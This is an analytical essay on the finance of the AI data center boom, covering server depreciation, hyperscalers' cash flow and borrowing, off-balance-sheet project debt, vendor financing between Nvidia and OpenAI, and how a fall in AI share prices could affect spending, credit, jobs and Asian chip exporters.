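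Fast growth widens the gap because most of the equipment is new and most of its cost has yet to be deducted from profit. Alphabet said in 2025 that about 60% of its capital expenditure went on servers. If the same is true of all four hyperscalers in 2026, they will buy roughly $440 billion of servers this year. Depreciation on those servers would be $73 billion a year if they last six years and $146 billion a year if they last three. The choice of lifespan for a single year's purchases therefore changes the companies' combined yearly profit by $73 billion, nearly three times what Alphabet earned last quarter.

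In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against US mortgages before 2008, brought the question to wide attention with a post on X. He accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by assuming their equipment would last too long. He thought two to three years was realistic because Nvidia brings out better chips every year or so. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle would overstate its profits by about 27% and Meta by about 21%. If he is right about Meta, a price-earnings ratio of 25 would be about 30 on corrected profits. Burry had disclosed bets against Nvidia shares, so he stood to gain if people believed him, but anyone can check his arithmetic. His estimate used spending forecasts that companies have since far exceeded, so the same assumptions would give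 a larger number today.

The companies had been lengthening the period over which they depreciate their servers, in several cases from three or four years to about six, and mostly before the AI boom. Meta moved to five and a half years in January 2025 and expected the change to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. In the same month, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI was advancing so quickly. The two companies buy similar equipment, so their opposite decisions suggest that neither knows how long it will stay useful.

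Nvidia answered Burry in a memo to Wall Street analysts later that month. It argued that its customers spread the cost of its chips over four to six years because the chips stay useful that long, and that chips from 2020 were still heavily used. Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, made the same case. He said that his company's 2020 chips were fully booked, and that when a contract for a batch of 2022 chips ended, a customer booked them at 95% of the original price. Cloud companies also move older chips to easier work. A chip that is too slow to train a leading model can still run models that answer ordinary customers' questions.

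Burry replied that a chip can be in use without being profitable, much as an airline may keep an old plane for busy holidays. He is right to separate the two, because depreciation is meant to track a chip's value, not whether it still works. Intrator's evidence is therefore better than Nvidia's, since it concerns prices, but it comes from a period when computing was scarce and customers took whatever they could get. A better test would be a year in which demand weakened while new chips kept arriving. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, so their owners would have to cut rents first, and the lifespans in the accounts could prove too long all at once.

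The dispute doesn't affect free cash flow, which deducts the full price of a server when the company pays for it. Free cash flow at the four hyperscalers has fallen by about 70% over the past year, and their stocks look much more expensive by this measure than by their price-earnings ratios. But free cash flow overstates how expensive they are, because it also deducts the full price of a building upfront, even if the building will last thirty years.

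## Who finances the data centers, and who would bear the losses

In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas said that debt was not paying for AI investment, and he expected a crash to hurt shareholders more than banks. But a year later, the companies building data centers are borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars. The richest companies in the world owe some of this debt, while repayment of other debts depends on the rent from a single site.

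### What the hyperscalers earn and what they spend

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $1.79 on capital expenditure for every dollar of cash its business brought in. The table compares the four hyperscalers, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Spent per dollar brought in | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | $1.79 | −33.5 |
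| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | $1.21 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | $1.06 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | up to 63.8 | 45.2 | about $0.71 | +18.6 |

The free cash flow figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese comparison of the companies' results. Amazon's spending figure comes from 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. It is a little below Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion, probably because Amazon subtracts incentives and proceeds from equipment sales. For Amazon and Microsoft, cash from operations is calculated from free cash flow and spending. Microsoft's figure is an upper limit because its capital expenditure includes leased equipment that it pays for over several years.

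One quarter's results can be unrepresentative. Alphabet's shortfall would have been about $4 billion without the $5.2 billion European Union fine it paid during the quarter. But Rijo calculates that Alphabet must spend another $63–73 billion by the end of December to meet its plan for the year. If its business brings in only as much cash as last quarter, it will be $21–31 billion short. Microsoft's surplus was partly due to suppliers delivering data center capacity late, which kept its spending about $5 billion below plan.

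Amazon's shortfall is the hardest to explain away. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion over the 12 months to September, 29% more than a year earlier, but it spent $42.4 billion more than that, according to Amazon (2026). The year before, it had a surplus of $14.8 billion.

### How much they borrow

Bond sales more than fill the gap. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, lists about $99 billion of bonds from Amazon in 2026, $80 billion from Alphabet and $25 billion each from Meta and Oracle, a software company that now rents out data centers on a large scale. Matt Brill manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, whose funds may own some of those listed.

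Brill also writes that Microsoft issued no debt this year. But Ifeng's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), a Chinese account of research by the Goldman Sachs credit strategist Amanda Lynam, describes a Microsoft bond sale of more than $25 billion, its first in dollars since 2017. The conflict is probably a matter of dates. Brill's column appeared on 30 November, but its figures seem to date from October. They add up to $229 billion. Goldman counted $296 billion of bonds from the five companies by early November, and subtracting the $67 billion they sold in about a week around the end of October leaves exactly that amount.

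Goldman's figure of $296 billion in debt equals 36% of the five companies' capital expenditure for 2026, but some of that money is for 2027, so debt has paid for a smaller share of this year's building. The companies know that investors may not always be so willing to lend. In one morning, Oracle used up a borrowing limit that it had meant to last four years.

Goldman expects the same companies to sell about $440 billion of bonds in 2027, and it expects another $300 billion of borrowing for individual projects. Its total excludes neoclouds, chipmakers and electricity companies.

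The big borrowers can arguably afford their debts. Brill points out that hyperscalers' debts have grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. A household whose mortgage rose by $365,000 while its yearly income rose by $323,000 would not be in trouble. But the hyperscalers' earnings figure leaves out the cost of replacing worn-out chips, one of their largest costs.

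Meta's long-term debt rose from $58.74 billion at the end of 2025 to $83.66 billion at the end of June 2026, when it held $90.26 billion in cash and securities (Meta (2026)). It could therefore have repaid its bondholders in full. Its shares still fell after it reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow, although its earnings looked strong at first glance (Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Meta plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay for investment, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

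In January, three economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, wrote that the planned investment was too large for companies to cover from operating cash, so they would have to borrow, increasingly from private credit funds (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). They called the risks to financial stability "moderate," but thought the boom could last only if AI firms met high expectations for their earnings.

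By June the BIS had compared the AI boom with earlier booms that ended in an "eventual reversal in investment, inducing economy-wide recessions" (annual report, quoted in Fortune, 2026). The BIS calculated that the five largest hyperscalers would spend more than $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026, more than their earnings and free cash flow could support.

### How each kind of debt works

When Amazon sells a corporate bond, it promises to pay interest out of everything it earns, including shopping, advertising and cloud computing. If a data center built with the money stands empty, Amazon still owes the interest, and its shareholders bear the loss through lower profits. Bondholders lose money only if the whole company fails, or if they have to sell the bond after its price has fallen.

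A special-purpose company owns one project and has no other income. The best-known example is the company that owns Hyperion, a Meta data center campus in Louisiana. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl agreed on a $27 billion plan for the campus in October 2025.

1. Blue Owl's funds took 80% of a new company that would own the buildings and power equipment. Meta kept 20%.
2. A second company, which holds Blue Owl's share, sold about $27 billion of bonds due in 2049. The bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of them.
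3. The new company spends the money on construction, which Meta manages.
4. Meta rents the finished campus, at first for four years, with options to extend.
5. The rent pays the bondholders, and the owners keep what is left.

Meta gets the Hyperion data center without adding $27 billion of bonds to its own debts, and it can leave when a lease term ends. That flexibility costs Meta more, because the bonds carry 6.58% interest, roughly a percentage point more than Meta's own long-term bonds did at the time. The lease starts in 2029. If Meta left after four years, the bondholders would still be owed about 16 years of payments and would have to recover them from a vast campus in rural Louisiana. Meta therefore guaranteed that if it leaves during the campus's first 16 years of operation and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, it will pay compensation up to a fixed limit. Bondholders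 bear any loss beyond that limit.

*Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a BIS article from March 2026, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing." They are economically much like debt, but most of the obligation stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, borrows against its chips. It sets up a subsidiary to hold the chips and a contract in which a customer promises to pay for several years whether or not it uses the computing. Lenders advance money as the chips arrive. The customer pays into an account that the lenders control, and CoreWeave receives what remains after interest and repayments. The investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone led the first of these loans, for $2.3 billion in August 2023, and a second for $7.5 billion in May 2024.

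If the customer stops paying, the lenders can take the chips. But a customer is most likely to fail when demand for AI computing has dropped, and other lenders may be selling chips at the same time. Fast repayment is the lenders' main protection. If CoreWeave repays a $1 billion loan in equal parts over five years, it owes $600 million after two years. It would still owe about $950 million on a 20-year loan of the same size at 7%, repaid like a mortgage.

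Private credit funds raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals. A fund might lend to a neocloud or buy the bonds of a special-purpose company. If the borrower fails, the fund's investors bear the loss. They can't all take their money out at once, because funds either lock it up for years or limit withdrawals, often to 5% of the fund each quarter. These restrictions prevent the kind of run that makes a bank fail, but an investor who needs cash has to sell something else.

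The last structure is a lease guarantee, in which a financially strong company promises to cover a weaker tenant's obligations. In August 2025 the neocloud Fluidstack agreed to rent space from TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that was turning its sites into data centers. Few lenders would have financed construction on Fluidstack's promise alone, so Google agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of what Fluidstack owed. In return, Google received the right to buy about 14% of TeraWulf. The guarantee costs Google almost nothing in a good year, but Google would have to pay if Fluidstack failed, probably at a time when its own AI business was suffering too.

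### A data center whose rent falls

Suppose, using invented figures, that a special-purpose company builds a data center for $10 billion. Its owners put in $2 billion and borrow $8 billion at 7%, which they repay in 20 equal yearly installments of about $755 million. In the first year, $560 million of that is interest and $195 million reduces the loan. A tenant brings its own chips and pays $1.2 billion a year in rent, and running the site costs $200 million a year.

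The rent is fixed during the lease unless the tenant fails. When the lease ends, the tenant can bargain or leave. The table shows a year's finances at different rents, in millions of dollars.

| Yearly rent | Left after running costs | Interest (560) | Loan repayment (195) | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,000 | Paid | Paid | 245 |
| 960 (down 20%) | 760 | Paid | Paid | 5 |
| 840 (down 30%) | 640 | Paid | 80 paid | Nothing |
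| 760 (down 37%) | 560 | Paid | Nothing paid | Nothing |
| 600 (down 50%) | 400 | 400 paid | Nothing paid | Nothing |

The owners' income disappears once the rent has fallen by about a fifth. If it falls further, the company breaks its loan agreement even though it can still pay the interest, and lenders often agree to wait in the hope that rents recover. Once rent drops below $760 million a year, the site doesn't earn enough to pay the interest, and waiting only makes the debt larger.

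If the rent halves and the lenders take the site and sell it, a buyer who wants a 10% return over 20 years would pay about $3.4 billion for an income of $400 million a year. The $10 billion investment would have lost $6.6 billion, and who bears that loss depends on the contracts.

| How the builder borrowed | Hyperscaler loses | Outside owners lose | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hyperscaler built it and sold its own bonds | $6.6 billion | – | Nothing |
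| Special-purpose company, no guarantee | Nothing | $2 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Special-purpose company; the hyperscaler guaranteed a value of $6 billion | $2.6 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

Total AI debt is a poor guide to who is at risk, because that depends on who borrows and how strong the guarantees are. An extra $100 billion of Amazon bonds would mostly put Amazon's shareholders at risk. The same amount borrowed by special-purpose companies with weak guarantees would put insurers and pension savers at risk, even if it financed much the same data centers.

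### Nvidia, OpenAI and money that comes back

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a nonbinding letter of intent. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI brought at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia-equipped data centers into service. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) A month earlier, Jensen Huang had said that each gigawatt cost $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. Each $10 billion stage would therefore have come with about $35 billion of orders for Nvidia.

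The two companies never signed the full contract. Nvidia warned in a filing that November that they might not, and in February 2026 it bought $30 billion of shares in an OpenAI funding round instead. Amazon put in $50 billion at the same time. Nvidia's smaller investment did not come in stages tied to gigawatts. But as *The economics of the AI boom* describes, the money can still return to Nvidia as revenue when OpenAI spends it on computing that runs on Nvidia's chips.

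The accounting makes this loop look better than it is. Nvidia spends about 25 cents making each dollar's worth of products. If its entire $30 billion investment in OpenAI came back as sales, it would in effect have exchanged products that cost about $7.5 billion to make for OpenAI shares priced at $30 billion. It would report $30 billion of revenue and, at its usual margins, $20 billion of operating profit, even though no outside customer had paid for the products.

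Defenders call this ordinary vendor finance, in which a seller helps its customers pay. General Motors has lent money to car buyers since 1919, and aircraft makers lend to airlines. A supplier knows its customers' business well, so it can take risks that a bank would refuse. Nvidia also bought shares in OpenAI, which never has to repay that money, so the investment can't push it into bankruptcy. The chips are also in heavy use. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that customers take up new AI capacity almost as fast as the company installs it.

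Critics point to Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans by 2000. When customers such as the telecom company Winstar collapsed in 2001, Lucent lost both the money it had lent them and their future orders. Financing customers can also raise a supplier's market value by much more than the sales it adds. If investors expected Nvidia to make $30 billion of these sales every year, and valued the after-tax profit on them at 23 times, as they did Nvidia's profit in early October, the sales would add about $385 billion to its market value.

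The defenders are closer to the truth about this deal. The $30 billion investment equals about 6% of Nvidia's latest annualized sales, and some of the money went to salaries, electricity and other companies' chips. Nvidia's sales would have grown enormously even without it.

The critics have a stronger case about lending. OpenAI has promised its suppliers about $1.15 trillion over roughly a decade, including $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft, according to *The economics of the AI boom*, a personal research page. Suppliers and their lenders treat such promises as future income. Microsoft has $677 billion of signed business yet to deliver, by 王's account. If OpenAI has paid little of its $250 billion so far, more than a third of that total depends on one loss-making customer. Microsoft would survive losing OpenAI, but Oracle is more exposed because it has borrowed heavily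 to build for OpenAI and has much less other income. Investors have already demanded more interest from Oracle.

### Who holds the debt, and what outsiders can see

Most of the lenders are not banks. Pimco and BlackRock bought large amounts of the Hyperion bonds for the funds they manage. CoreWeave's 2024 loan came from private credit funds and CDPQ, which invests Quebec's public pension money.

| Holder | What it typically holds | What outsiders can see |
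|---|---|---|
| Bond funds | Hyperscalers' bonds and some special-purpose bonds | Funds open to the public list their holdings several times a year |
| Life insurers | The same bonds, and loans from private sales | US insurers list their bonds yearly, but some carry ratings that agencies don't publish |
| Pension funds | Bonds and stakes in private credit funds | Often the name of the fund, rarely the loans inside it |
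| Private credit funds | Loans against chips, and construction loans | Funds listed on an exchange publish their loans; the others report only to their investors |
| Banks | Construction loans, and credit lines to funds and special-purpose companies | Total lending to non-bank lenders, but seldom what those lenders do with the money |

Regulators worry most about the gaps in the last two rows. A private credit fund usually estimates the value of its own loans, so a loan can keep its full value on paper for months after the borrower runs into trouble. No public record adds up the guarantees, though companies do disclose large promises in the notes to their accounts. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's latest filing, some running past 2031. Most of these are promises to buy or rent things and don't count as debt, but many would be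 just as hard for Alphabet to get out of.

In November the Federal Reserve put American banks' exposure to AI at nearly $1 trillion, according to EconoTimes, and Michael Barr put all AI financing obligations above $3 trillion. Likely losses are much smaller than exposure. A 10% loss on that $1 trillion would be $100 billion, or four to five months of US bank earnings at the 2024 level of roughly $270 billion a year. That would hurt banks but not bring down the system unless a few of them hold most of the exposure, which can't be determined from the public figures.

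*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes three ways the trouble could spread beyond the original losses. First, a special-purpose company may need to replace a short-term loan with a longer one just as lenders become unwilling to make one, which would leave the bank behind the short-term loan still holding it. Second, private credit funds tend to lend freely in good times and pull back together in bad ones. Third, guarantees come due all at once, because tenants who all sell AI computing are likely to fail together, while a hyperscaler might have given a dozen guarantees on the assumption that at most two tenants would fail.

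The risk from bank lending to funds is the hardest to judge, because the lending can spread losses even when the bank looks safe. If a fund borrows $40 for every $60 from its investors, the bank loses nothing until the fund's loans have lost 60% of their value. But when values fall, the bank can demand more security or quicker repayment. The fund then has to sell good loans, and other funds have to mark down the similar loans they hold.

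### How lenders reacted in November 2026

The credit spread is the extra interest that a borrower pays compared with the government, and it rises when lenders are more worried. On 4 November, according to Ifeng, the spread was about 89 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for financially strong companies borrowing in dollars and about 324 for riskier ones. Both were close to their highs for the year, set in March, and the worst days for AI shares were still to come. Goldman expected spreads to pass those highs before early December.

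A reading of 89 is low by historical standards, so lenders as a group were not expecting a wave of failures. The same kind of measure reached about 400 in March 2020 and more than 600 in late 2008.

Bond investors did start to charge AI companies more. To sell a large new bond, a company usually offers slightly more interest than its existing bonds pay. In early November, AI-related borrowers offered about 18 basis points extra on average, while others offered less than 7. AI borrowers had been paying about 8 extra since the start of 2025. On a $25 billion bond, 18 basis points comes to $45 million a year, which is a small expense for a hyperscaler. Much of the rise was due to the amount of debt on sale. Companies had raised $501 billion this year through dollar bonds of $10 billion or more, about two-thirds of it for AI. By early November, this year's strong corporate bonds had earned buyers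 only 0.1% more than government bonds.

Conditions for the sector seem to have worsened as the month went on. On 12 November, Daily Chartbook's *Credit spreads on hyperscalers and big chip companies have blown out* (2026) reported a sharp rise in spreads for the largest AI companies. By then, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), banks and loan investors were tightening terms on AI projects even when a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, and neoclouds had shelved bond sales. That article is an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report, so it deserves some caution, but it fits Brill's account from inside the market. Brill says buyers want faster repayment, prefer finished buildings to construction sites, and ask for stronger leases and more collateral.

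Brill also says that the flood of AI bonds has not affected the broader market, where spreads were in the high 70s. The column's other figures seem to date from October, so this claim is weak evidence about late November. The Bank of England's judgment on 26 November that the sell-off had spread little to other markets is better evidence, because it was made after the low of 20 November.

In the autumn, hyperscalers could still raise tens of billions within days at slightly higher borrowing costs, but some lenders were unwilling to lend to neoclouds at almost any interest rate. Neoclouds need new loans to fill the orders they have already taken. In a longer fall in AI shares, the weakest companies would likewise probably lose access to credit long before the strongest had to pay much more for it.

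### Which view the debts support

Gourinchas's premise is out of date and no longer justifies dismissing the risk of a crisis. The conclusion has held up better, because the largest borrowers are also the most able to stop borrowing. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, and 王 reports that the rating agency S&P Global expects a similar path. If the four biggest spend a trillion dollars in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, cutting that by a fifth would close a gap of this size, as long as their other businesses held up. Commitments like Alphabet's would slow the cut but not prevent it.

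Such a cut would do the most damage to companies that had borrowed on the assumption that it would never come. Neocloud owners would probably lose nearly everything. Lenders to special-purpose companies would be the next to lose money. Most of them are funds and insurers, so savers would bear much of the loss over several years as loans went unpaid. This would be closer to the telecom crash of 2001 than to the 2008 crisis, when banks had borrowed most of the money they used to buy mortgage debt and had to sell within days. The Bank of England and the IMF are right that outsiders can't see enough of the guarantees and private loans to rule out something worse.

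The balance could change quickly. If Goldman's forecast is right, hyperscalers and data center projects will borrow about $740 billion in 2027, two and a half times what the hyperscalers had raised in bonds by early November. A crash at the end of that year would come when lenders whose only security is the rent held much more of the industry's debt.

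## How falling share prices reach spending, jobs and growth

A long fall in share prices could cost some waiters, shop assistants and builders their jobs, even though most of them own few AI shares and have lent nothing to a data center. Shareholders would spend less, companies would build less, and lenders would become more cautious. Chip exporters in Asia would also lose orders. These effects differ greatly in size and in how long they take.

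### Household spending

When share prices fall, shareholders are poorer and some of them spend less. Economists call this the wealth effect. It is hard to measure because share prices also reflect what investors expect. If investors sell because they expect a recession, and it comes, spending will fall after share prices even if the fall in share prices did nothing to cause it.

*Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) compares US counties to separate the effect of share prices from the effect of national news. Residents of some counties own far more shares, relative to local pay, than residents of others. If restaurants in those counties hire faster than restaurants elsewhere after a quarter in which share prices rise, national news is unlikely to explain the difference, because every county had the same news.

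1. The economists estimated each county's share wealth from the dividends that residents reported on their tax returns between 1989 and 2015. They added an estimate for retirement accounts, since about a third of household share wealth sits in accounts that don't show up in those returns.
2. For each quarter, they multiplied that wealth by the return on the whole US stock market and divided the result by the county's yearly pay.
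3. They then followed jobs and pay in about 2,900 counties over the next two and a half years. They allowed for each county's mix of industries, for events that affected its whole state, and for the chance that rich counties also react more strongly to house prices, bond prices or national income.

Shops, hotels and restaurants sell mostly to people nearby, while factories, farms and mines sell mostly to people elsewhere. If rising share prices affect a county through its shareholders' spending, only the businesses that sell locally should respond, and the economists found this pattern. When residents' share wealth rose by an amount equal to 1% of a county's yearly pay, payroll in shops, hotels and restaurants was about 0.03% higher seven quarters later. Homebuilding responded strongly, but employment in factories, farms and mines did not change. If the cause had been cheaper finance for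 companies or good news about productivity, factories should have gained too.

To convert payroll into spending, the economists assumed that two-thirds of each dollar spent becomes pay, and that each new dollar of spending leads to another 50 cents of local spending. Two-thirds times 1.5 is 1, so the change in payroll equals the initial change in spending, about 3.2 cents a year for each dollar of share wealth. Slightly lower values for both assumptions give 4 cents. The statistical margin of error is wider, at roughly 1.3 to 5.2 cents.

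Other methods give a wide range of estimates. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues cite a Swedish study that found about 3 cents among the richer households who own most of the shares, an older American study that found 5 to 15 cents, and two comparisons of US states that found almost no effect. Three cents is a sensible middle figure, though the effect of a crash could be half or twice that.

If households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a $10 trillion loss would reduce spending by about $300 billion a year, or about 1% of US output of roughly $32 trillion. The table applies the same calculation to falls of other sizes, using Menzie Chinn's figure of $51 trillion for households' shares and funds in mid-2025.

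| Fall in share prices | Household loss | Cut in yearly spending | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (record to 4 December 2026) | $3.4 trillion | $100 billion | 0.3% |
| 11.6% (record to 20 November 2026) | $5.9 trillion | $180 billion | 0.6% |
| 20% | $10.2 trillion | $310 billion | 1.0% |
| 40% | $20.4 trillion | $610 billion | 1.9% |

The main index rose by about a quarter between mid-2025 and its record in October 2026, so households probably had more to lose by then and the dollar figures are probably too low. The last row is close to the loss Gita Gopinath imagined.

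If nobody acted to prevent it, output would fall by more than the initial fall in spending. A waiter who loses shifts also spends less, which reduces other people's incomes in turn. By the study's national estimate, each dollar of lost share wealth would reduce total pay by at least 3.2 cents if the Federal Reserve did not respond. If pay is two-thirds of output, output would fall by at least 4.8 cents. For a $10 trillion loss of share wealth, that is about $480 billion, or around 1.5% of GDP.

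A fall in share prices lowers growth only temporarily. If spending ends up 1% lower after two years, growth is about half a point lower in each of those years and then recovers, but the lost output does not come back by itself. In the county data, the effect starts small, perhaps because people take time to notice their losses or change their habits, and takes about seven quarters to reach full size. A fall in late 2026 would therefore have its full effect in the summer of 2028 if prices stayed down.

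Because households adjust their spending slowly, they were probably still responding to earlier gains when the autumn sell-off began. Most Fed policymakers at a June 2026 meeting thought that stock gains and tax refunds had supported spending, particularly among people with higher incomes, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC minutes participants generally saw upside risks to price stability as elevated* (2026). On 4 December the main index was still about 6% higher than a year before. The first sign of a wealth effect may therefore be slower spending growth, well before any fall in spending.

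### Who owns the shares, and who loses the work

The richest tenth of American households own well over four-fifths of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1%. If shares fall by 30% and families cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar they lose, a family with $5,000 of shares in a retirement account loses $1,500 and spends $45 a year less. A family with $5 million in shares loses $1.5 million and spends $45,000 a year less, which is about what a full-time shop assistant or waiter earns in a year.

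Rich shareholders can easily absorb a loss, so they cut spending less per dollar lost than others would. Households also spend much more of an extra dollar of cash income than of an extra dollar of share wealth. The 3.2 cents already reflects the weaker response of the rich, because counties' share wealth belongs mostly to their richer residents. The total effect is still large because these residents own so many shares.

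Most of the people who lose work when share prices fall are not the shareholders who lost money. Jobs disappear first in restaurants, shops and homebuilding, especially in places where shareholders live. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that if share prices fell 20% and the Fed did not respond, total US pay would be at least 1.7% lower after two years and hours worked at least 0.7% lower. Those figures use 2015 data, when household share wealth was 2.67 times yearly pay. It is now closer to four times, so the same fall would reduce pay by about 2.5%.

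Concentrated share ownership also makes the effect on spending hard to spot in surveys. Most respondents to the University of Michigan's survey own few shares, so its sentiment index could keep rising while the richest tenth cut their spending.

### Business investment

Companies whose shares have fallen are more likely to cancel data centers. The harm to US growth would depend on where the equipment comes from.

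GDP measures what a country produces. When a US cloud company buys $100 of servers, statisticians add $100 to investment. If $80 of that went to factories in Taiwan, they also subtract $80 of imports, so the purchase adds only $20 to US GDP, and canceling it would remove only that $20.

Estimates of how much AI spending has added to US growth differ widely. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year, although it made up only 4% of GDP. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment contributed nearly one percentage point of growth in the first nine months of 2025, or about two-fifths of the total. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution close to zero for the full year, because so much of the equipment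 was imported.

These estimates differ partly because Furman's and the St. Louis Fed's include spending on imported equipment, while Hatzius subtracts it. They also count different categories of spending. Official statistics have no line for AI, so anyone who counts all software and computers includes office laptops and payroll programs. It is also unclear which country's output should include Nvidia's profit, because the company designs chips in California and has them made in Taiwan. Furman also pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown faster, so his 92% doesn't mean that growth would have stopped without AI.

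The effect of a crash on growth would depend partly on how much it changed investment, because investment adds to growth only when it rises, however high it already is. The four hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, and their spending has been rising by around $240 billion a year since 2024. That annual rise is about 0.75% of US output, before subtracting imports and what the companies build abroad. The table shows what different plans for 2027 would do to growth, assuming that 60% of the money buys imported equipment, roughly the share that Alphabet spends on servers.

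| Hyperscalers' spending in 2027 | Change from 2026 | Effect on US growth before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to $1 trillion | +$270 billion | +0.8 points | +0.3 points |
| Stays the same | None | None | None |
| Falls by a fifth | −$146 billion | −0.5 points | −0.2 points |
| Falls by half | −$365 billion | −1.1 points | −0.5 points |

Even halving the budgets would directly reduce US output by only about half as much as a 20% fall in all share prices would eventually reduce household spending. This supports The Economist's view that consumers are the larger risk. But forecasters who expect a trillion dollars of spending have already included the first row in their forecasts, so an outcome in the last row would fall about 0.8 points short of them. The table also leaves out neoclouds, power companies and the suppliers that have expanded to serve them.

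Investment could fall even if AI raises productivity as much as hoped. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warned that competition might still keep AI companies from charging much for their products. Lower expected profits could then reduce investment and set off an abrupt fall in markets.

Cuts to data center construction would reach builders and electricians fairly slowly, because companies rarely abandon half-finished buildings and contracts with suppliers run for years. Companies would first cut orders for sites not yet begun, and construction jobs would then fall over perhaps the next two to four quarters. Some of those workers could move to building housing or factories, which have had to compete with data centers for electricians. The IMF expects such moves to be costly if technology investment drops sharply.

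### Credit

Lenders who lose money on data centers may lend less to other borrowers, and nervous lenders may cut back before they have lost anything. Higher interest rates do much less damage than refusals to renew loans. If American companies refinance $1.5 trillion of debt in a year at rates one percentage point higher, they pay an extra $15 billion in interest, or about 0.05% of US output. But when a lender refuses to renew a loan at any rate, a restaurant chain that would have survived a bad year can close, and all its staff lose their jobs.

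The risk is greater when banks hold the bad loans than when funds and insurers do. Fed policymakers discussed financial risks in October 2026 and thought current weaknesses could make a shock slightly worse than in the past, according to a second Eastmoney report on the minutes. They singled out high asset prices and heavy borrowing by hedge funds, and saw strong banks and healthy household finances as the main protection. Il Sole 24 Ore's account of the July minutes says the extra return investors expect for owning shares had fallen to a level last seen in the dot-com bubble, so a cut in technology companies' earnings forecasts could trigger a broad sell-off.

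Markets reprice credit within days, and lenders could start refusing loans within a quarter or two, so credit is the quickest way for a crash to hurt American companies outside AI. Some of the harm is offset because investors who sell shares often buy government bonds, which pushes down yields and mortgage rates. When a weak jobs report pushed the ten-year yield down from 5.07% to 5.01% on 4 December, shares in the homebuilder D.R. Horton rose 1.9%, according to the Associated Press. A move out of shares would lower mortgage rates in the same way, which would help homebuilders, among the businesses most exposed to the wealth effect.

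### South Korea and Taiwan

Because the US imports most of its AI hardware, a canceled order does more harm in Asia than in the US. If American companies canceled $50 billion of servers from Taiwan, US investment and imports would both fall by $50 billion, leaving US output unchanged. Taiwan's exports would fall by $50 billion, in an economy that produces about $1 trillion a year. Even if half the value of the servers came from parts that Taiwan imports, it would lose about 2.5% of its output.

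South Korea supplies the memory chips, and semiconductors made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025. Memory is especially risky because factories are expensive to idle, so producers keep making chips when demand drops. Prices then collapse, and export earnings fall by a larger percentage than the number of chips sold. In 2023, after a slump in sales of phones, computers and ordinary servers, South Korea's chip exports fell by about 24%. The economy still grew by 1.4%, which suggests that a chip slump alone need not cause a recession there, but chips were a smaller share of its exports then.

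South Korea and Taiwan also import nearly all their oil and gas, so the war with Iran has raised their costs, which chip sales have helped to pay. In July 2026 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, with the war hurting energy importers and AI demand helping countries that supply technology, according to Portugal Global's *Global economy in crosscurrents of war and technology*. South Korea and Taiwan are in both groups, so a crash would leave them with fewer chip sales to cover their higher energy costs.

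Trade could respond within weeks. South Korea publishes its exports for the first 20 days of each month almost immediately afterwards, so a drop in AI orders would probably appear in that data before it appeared in American jobs or GDP figures.

### What official scenarios assume

Official bodies have published many warnings about AI shares but few numbers. The most direct figures come from the IMF's scenario, which the table compares with the Fed's 2025 test of whether large banks could survive a severe recession and with the county study's national estimate.

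| Scenario | Fall in share prices | Other assumptions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | A "moderate correction" in AI stocks | Tighter credit | World growth 0.4 points lower |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 20%, all US shares | The Fed does not respond | US pay at least 1.7% lower and hours 0.7% lower after two years |
| Fed bank stress test, 2025 | About 50%, all US shares | House prices fall by a third; unemployment reaches 10% | US output 7.8% lower at its worst |

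The stress test is the least informative about AI. The Fed chose a severe recession to test whether banks could cope, so the 7.8% is an assumption. Falling house prices and mass unemployment account for much of the damage in that scenario, and a crash in AI shares might cause neither.

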